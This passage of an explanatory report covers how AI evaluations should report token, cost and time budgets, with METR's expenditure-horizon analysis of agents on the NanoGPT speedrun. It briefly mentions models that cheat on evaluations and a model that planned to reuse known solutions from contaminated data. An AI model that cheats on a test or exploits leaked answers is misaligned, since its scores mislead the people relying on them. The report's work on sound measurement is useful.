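- Every limit, its unit and what happens when a run reaches it. This includes limits on single calls. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call and each call at 90 minutes, in addition to their limit on total tokens. They re-ran every run that hit the 90-minute timeout, so it could not lower a score.
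- Which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues leave out the tokens used by the model that grades the answers.
- How many runs ended for each reason, with solved and unsolved runs counted separately.
- The model version, reasoning effort and provider. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same model can be materially less capable at one provider than at another. One provider may offer a shorter context window, for example, or run the model at lower numerical precision.
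- The scaffold, its version and what it does when the context window is full.
- The number of attempts and submissions, any feedback, and how the evaluator combined the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that it averages ARC-AGI-2 results across tasks, while the official score uses a different method.
- Whether the agent knew its budget.
- The cost of all runs, including failed ones, with the prices and their date.
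- Which tasks the evaluator used to choose the settings. NAAIMES recommends keeping these separate from the tasks behind the final score, because settings tuned on the test tasks can make a model look better than it is.
- The score at several budgets, ideally as a full score curve.

Units are easy to confuse. McFadyen and colleagues give the usual budget on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in a table but as 64,000 output tokens in the text. For a single answer to a short question, the two are nearly the same. But if a model submits twelve answers of 5,000 tokens each and rereads the earlier ones every time, it writes 60,000 tokens and uses about 390,000 in total.

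If the curve is still rising at the limit, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound, for example "at least 60% with 10 million total tokens". McFadyen and colleagues call such scores "budget-censored lower bounds". The bound applies to the average score under the stated conditions, so it still needs an error margin. A model that cheated, or that got feedback its users won't have, may score below the bound in practice.

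### Ways to score a curve

A curve contains more information than most readers want, so evaluators often reduce it to one number. METR has reviewed ways to do this, which it defines using s(x), the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x), the score people reach for the same money.

Suppose two agents and a team of engineers work on an open-ended optimisation task. Agent A finds the easy improvements quickly and then runs out of ideas. Agent B starts slowly but keeps improving. The engineers gain one point for every $200, which is two hours of work at $100 an hour. With x in dollars, the invented curves are

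s_A(x) = 30x / (x + 50),

s_B(x) = 12 · log₁₀(x/10) for x above 10, and

s_H(x) = x / 200.

The first group of metrics uses only the agents' curves.

| Metric | Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) at x = $1,000 | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| | s(x) at x = $10,000 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Score at the plateau | s(x) where the slope falls below 1 point per tenfold increase | 29.6 | Undefined |
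| Spending at fixed score | Smallest x with s(x) ≥ 20 | $100 | $464 |
| | Smallest x with s(x) ≥ 35 | Undefined | $8,250 |
| Returns to spending, in points per tenfold increase | ds / d(log₁₀ x) at $100 | 15.4 | 12.0 |
| | The same at $1,000 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Returns to spending, as an elasticity | d(log s) / d(log x) at $100 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Score adjusted for spending | Maximum of s(x) − x/v, if a point is worth v = $50 | 20.0 | 11.8 |
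| | The same for v = $2,000 | 28.3 | 31.0 |

Agent A scores higher at budgets up to about $2,870 and Agent B scores higher beyond that, so their ranking at fixed spending depends on the amount. B has no plateau score because its curve never levels off. Its score at the highest tested budget can't serve as a substitute because that is another score at fixed spending. A has no cost for reaching 35 points because it never scores that high.

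Which agent gains more from extra spending can also depend on how the gain is measured. At $100, the same proportional increase in spending adds more points to A's score but raises B's score by a larger percentage. METR suggests choosing the measure that turns the observed curve into a straight line, if either does.

The adjusted score requires the evaluator to say how much a point is worth in dollars. Each agent then gets the budget that suits it best. If a point is worth $50, the budgets are about $224 for A and $261 for B, and A wins. If a point is worth $2,000, the extra spending on B pays off.

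The other metrics compare the agents with people.

| Metric | Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent time | Time people need to reach s(x), for x = $1,000 | 57 hours | 48 hours |
| | The same for x = $10,000 | 60 hours | 72 hours |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest x with s(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $5,950 | $6,800 |
| Saving compared with people | Maximum of (human cost of reaching s(x)) − x | $4,950 | $3,800 |
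| Human cost divided by agent cost | For 20 points | 40 | 8.6 |
| | For 35 points | Undefined | 0.85 |

The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people do better than the agent. Agent B has a longer horizon than agent A, but A saves more money. A sensible buyer would spend about $500 on A to get 27 points cheaply, then switch to the engineers, because the next point costs less from them. METR thinks the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

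The expenditure horizon is undefined when people never catch up with the agents. If the engineers could not get beyond 25 points however long they worked, both agents would stay ahead at every larger budget. METR notes that the cost ratio at a fixed score can still be used when agents are better than people at every budget.

Many evaluators simplify the human comparison to a pass or a fail. According to METR, the system card for Claude Opus 5 does this for several AI research tasks, comparing the model's score with what a person achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. In the example, the engineers reach 20 points in 40 hours. Both agents pass that threshold with a budget of $1,000, so a pass-or-fail result hides the difference of almost five points between them, while their human-equivalent times would still show that one did better.

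### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR (2026) tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record since January 2025. METR corrected these estimates upward to match the interviews and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

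METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a March 2026 record. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. The agents could test their changes as often as they liked, and because the timings are noisy, a change that does nothing can appear to help. If an agent tries 100 such changes, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.2 points, the best one will appear to help by about 0.5 points. METR therefore re-timed every claimed improvement at least 40 times. After that, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

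The two best results depend heavily on the estimated human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says that the ranking is roughly the same in all three cases, but GPT-5.5 leads in the first. The invented agents also swap ranks if human labor becomes cheaper. At $50 per point, A's horizon is $1,450 and B's is $1,260. The $14,400 figure is also weak because METR spent no more than $10,000 on a run, so the figure is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have stopped improving by then.

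The true human cost may be well above $2,500 because METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one interviewed contributor reported spending on general thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of 18 records. Adding these 28 hours to the average of 24 hours per record would roughly double the human cost and raise Opus 4.8's horizon to around $7,000.

The human estimate also leaves out computing costs, although experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. This omission matters fairly little because the contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on computing, or $170 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work. METR thinks its agents used their GPUs inefficiently, but it also thinks cheaper experiments would barely change the horizons because the agents made most of their progress early.

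This early levelling off also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the improvement. According to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run would mostly look for ones the first had already found. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants, largely by adjusting a few settings. The contest's maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but the acceptable ideas accounted for only 60% of the measured speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

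METR discarded an earlier set of runs that started from a November 2024 record because the models already had information about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements. A curve from such runs rises quickly at low budgets because the agent can reuse known solutions.

The agents' best results cut training time by about 1 to 1.5%, similar to one or two human contributions. METR concludes that autonomous agents had so far contributed little to progress in this contest, on which people had spent an estimated $250,000 worth of time. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the horizons apply to an earlier generation of models.

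### One long run or separate runs

An evaluator can obtain a curve of score against budget from one long run per task or from separate runs at each budget. The two methods give the same curve only if the agent doesn't plan according to its budget.

Suppose an agent that expects to have 1 million tokens starts repairing a program immediately and succeeds 40% of the time. If it expects 10 million, it spends the first 2 million writing tests and eventually succeeds 80% of the time. A curve drawn from the 10-million-token runs shows 0% at 1 million tokens, because the agent is still writing tests at that point, while separate runs with a 1-million-token limit show 40%. Both methods give 80% at 10 million. The long runs are enough to check whether the score is still rising near 10 million tokens, but they would mislead someone planning to use the agent with a small budget.

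METR thinks agents and people should ideally both know their budget and how the evaluator will score them, though it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice. A few separate runs at one or two lower budgets would show whether it matters for a given agent. The evaluator can plot these as single points next to the curve.

A budget can also be an average across tasks instead of a limit on each one. Suppose five tasks need 0.2 million tokens each and five need 1.8 million. With a limit of 1 million per task, an agent solves five. With 10 million shared across the tasks, which is the same average, it can solve all ten. A report should therefore state whether unused tokens from one task were available for another.

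### Tokens, dollars or hours

Tokens are the easiest unit to reproduce because the number a run uses does not depend on price or server speed. But the amount of text in a token varies between models, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The same file might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another.

Total tokens are also a poor guide to cost unless the evaluator breaks them down by type. In the 100-turn run from the first section, the model read 5.15 million tokens and wrote 50,000. If a provider charges $1 per million tokens for new text, 10 cents for text the model has read before and $5 for text the model writes, the run costs about 80 cents. Without the discount for rereading, it would cost $5.40.

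Dollar costs combine all of this into the number a buyer cares about, and they let us compare agents with people. However, dollar figures go out of date, and the relative cost of two models varies by benchmark. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, DeepSeek V4 cost 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini on one benchmark and 41% more on another.

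Weighted tokens are a possible compromise. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a secondary account, says that CAISI limited runs to 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other benchmarks. The weights presumably reflect the different prices of input and output tokens. If an evaluator publishes the weights, readers can compare costs without relying on prices from a particular month.

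Measuring by hours is useful when there is a deadline, but it doesn't show how much work happens in parallel. METR gave its NanoGPT agents 32 GPUs, up from 8 in its earlier tests, and let them run experiments at the same time. By METR's informal estimate, the agents then spent money on model calls about twice as fast. If scores were plotted against hours, this change would look like an improvement in the agent, even if each dollar achieved no more than before.

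The choice of axis also changes how agents compare with humans. METR's $10,000 budget pays for about 67 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. Comparing by elapsed time would instead match the agent's five days with 120 hours of human work, worth $18,000, and the agent would look worse. METR prefers to compare by cost, including the cost of experiments, because a laboratory deciding between people and agents has to pay for both.

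The best solution is to publish the number of tokens of each type (newly read, reread and written), the price of each type, and the elapsed time. Readers can then plot scores against tokens, cost or time, depending on what they need.

### How a logarithmic axis changes the picture

Evaluators usually plot budgets on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. Agent B's curve is then a straight line, which seems to show steady progress. Its score rises by 12 points with each tenfold increase from $10 to $10,000, but the first 12 points cost an extra $90, the next 12 cost $900 and the last 12 cost $9,000.

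The average price of one more point therefore rises from $7.50 to $750. Once spending passes about $1,040, the next point costs more from the agent than from an engineer, but the straight line doesn't show this change.

A linear axis shows the rising price of additional points, but it compresses the low-cost part of the curve. On an axis up to $10,000, the first $1,000 takes up a tenth of the width, and Agent A gains 96% of its points there. Agent B's curve may also seem to level off. A logarithmic axis is still better for most score curves, as long as the evaluator states the cost of the last few points beside it. METR accompanies its NanoGPT curves with a second graph showing how much speedup each doubling of spending adds.

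The vertical axis can mislead in a similar way when the score is a success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time for $10, 99% for $100 and 99.9% for $1,000. The curve looks almost flat, although each step prevents nine out of ten remaining failures. METR mentions an alternative scale for such cases,

−log₁₀(1 − p),

where p is the success rate. The three results become 1, 2 and 3, and the curve becomes a straight line. This scale suits work that an agent does unattended, where a rare failure can be expensive. It would exaggerate the value of the last step for someone who checks every result anyway.

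### Who publishes curves

Official guidance recommends reporting many of these details but makes the scaling curve optional or doesn't mention it. The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 advises evaluators to report reasoning effort with their results, document the provider and the number of trials, state how they combined repeated attempts, and keep full logs. It describes inference scaling as more relevant to agents, which are outside its scope, and refers readers to AISI's work. It also leaves open whether using a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

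For agents, NAAIMES points to voluntary draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. One public response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for covering agents' token, time and cost budgets and the conditions for stopping a run.

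According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Reproducibility seems to require publishing at least the resource limits, since nobody can repeat a test without knowing when to stop it.

Actual practice varies a lot:

| Publisher and subject | What it published | Budgets shown |
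|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber and other tasks | Success rates as the token budget rises | A curve |
| McFadyen and colleagues, seven benchmarks | Scores by total tokens | A curve |
| METR, NanoGPT | Speedup by dollars spent | A curve |
| OpenAI, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős | Probability of a solution as compute varies | A curve |
| ARC Prize, leaderboard | Score and cost per task, at several reasoning levels for some models | One or a few points |
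| Anthropic, research tasks in the Opus 5 system card | Comparison with a person's score after a set time | One human threshold per task |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | Safety conclusions for Deep Think at "high levels" of inference | No stated budget |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One score per benchmark | One point |

The OpenAI and Anthropic entries are based on METR's descriptions. The selection is too small to show how common curves are. In these examples, curves appear mainly in studies of inference scaling, while broad assessments of a new model give single scores.

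CAISI is more open about this problem than most organisations that publish single scores. It notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Without a curve of score against token budget, however, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the budget.

CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reports success rates with standard errors and describes its methods in appendices. But readers can't tell from standard errors that a limit was tight, as the earlier example of a time horizon under a token limit showed.

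### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers and gives a reader enough information to judge two models. Each model made five attempts at each of 100 tasks, for 500 runs per model.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million total tokens | 31% | 44% |
| Score at 5 million | 53% | 55% |
| Score at 10 million (the limit) | 60% ± 4 | 55% ± 4 |
| Successes between 5 and 10 million | 35 runs | 1 run |
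| Unsolved runs that reached the limit | 28% | 2% |
| Runs that ended with a wrong answer | 11% | 42% |
| Runs lost to technical faults | 1% | 1% |
| Average cost of a run | $2.10 | $0.80 |
| Cost per success | $3.50 | $1.45 |
| How to quote the score | At least 60%, still rising | 55%, level |

Below the table, the evaluator would state the conditions: "Both models ran at high reasoning effort in the same scaffold (version 2.3), which summarised the conversation when it reached 130,000 tokens. The agents were told their budget, could submit one answer and got no feedback. Each task allowed eight hours and three times the recommended memory, and no run reached either limit. Scores at lower budgets come from the same runs. Costs are based on prices on 1 October 2026."

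A reader given only the scores at 10 million tokens would see a five-point lead that could be due to chance. The other rows show that Model X could reach up to 88% with a higher token limit, even if the runs lost to technical faults still count as failures, while Model Y could reach only about 57%. For someone who can use only 1 million tokens per task, though, Model Y is clearly better.

### A reader's checklist

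1. Find the limit and its unit. If a report says only "tokens", it may mean output tokens or total tokens, which can differ a hundredfold on a long run.
2. Add the share of unsolved runs that reached the limit to the score. The sum is the most the model could have scored with a higher limit. If the report doesn't give this share, don't take a low score as proof of a weak model.
3. Check whether the score was still rising in the last doubling of the budget, and how many successes that rests on.
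4. Before comparing two scores, make sure that the limits, scaffold, attempts and feedback match. A developer's own figure and an independent one often come from different set-ups.
5. If the score counts the best of several attempts, ask whether you could recognise the right one.
6. Read the score at the budget you would actually use. If the curve ends below that budget, treat the last score as a lower bound.
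7. Recalculate the cost with current prices and include the failed runs.
8. If the report compares AI with people, look for the wage, the hours and any costs left out on either side. Then see whether the conclusion survives if the human cost is half or twice as high.
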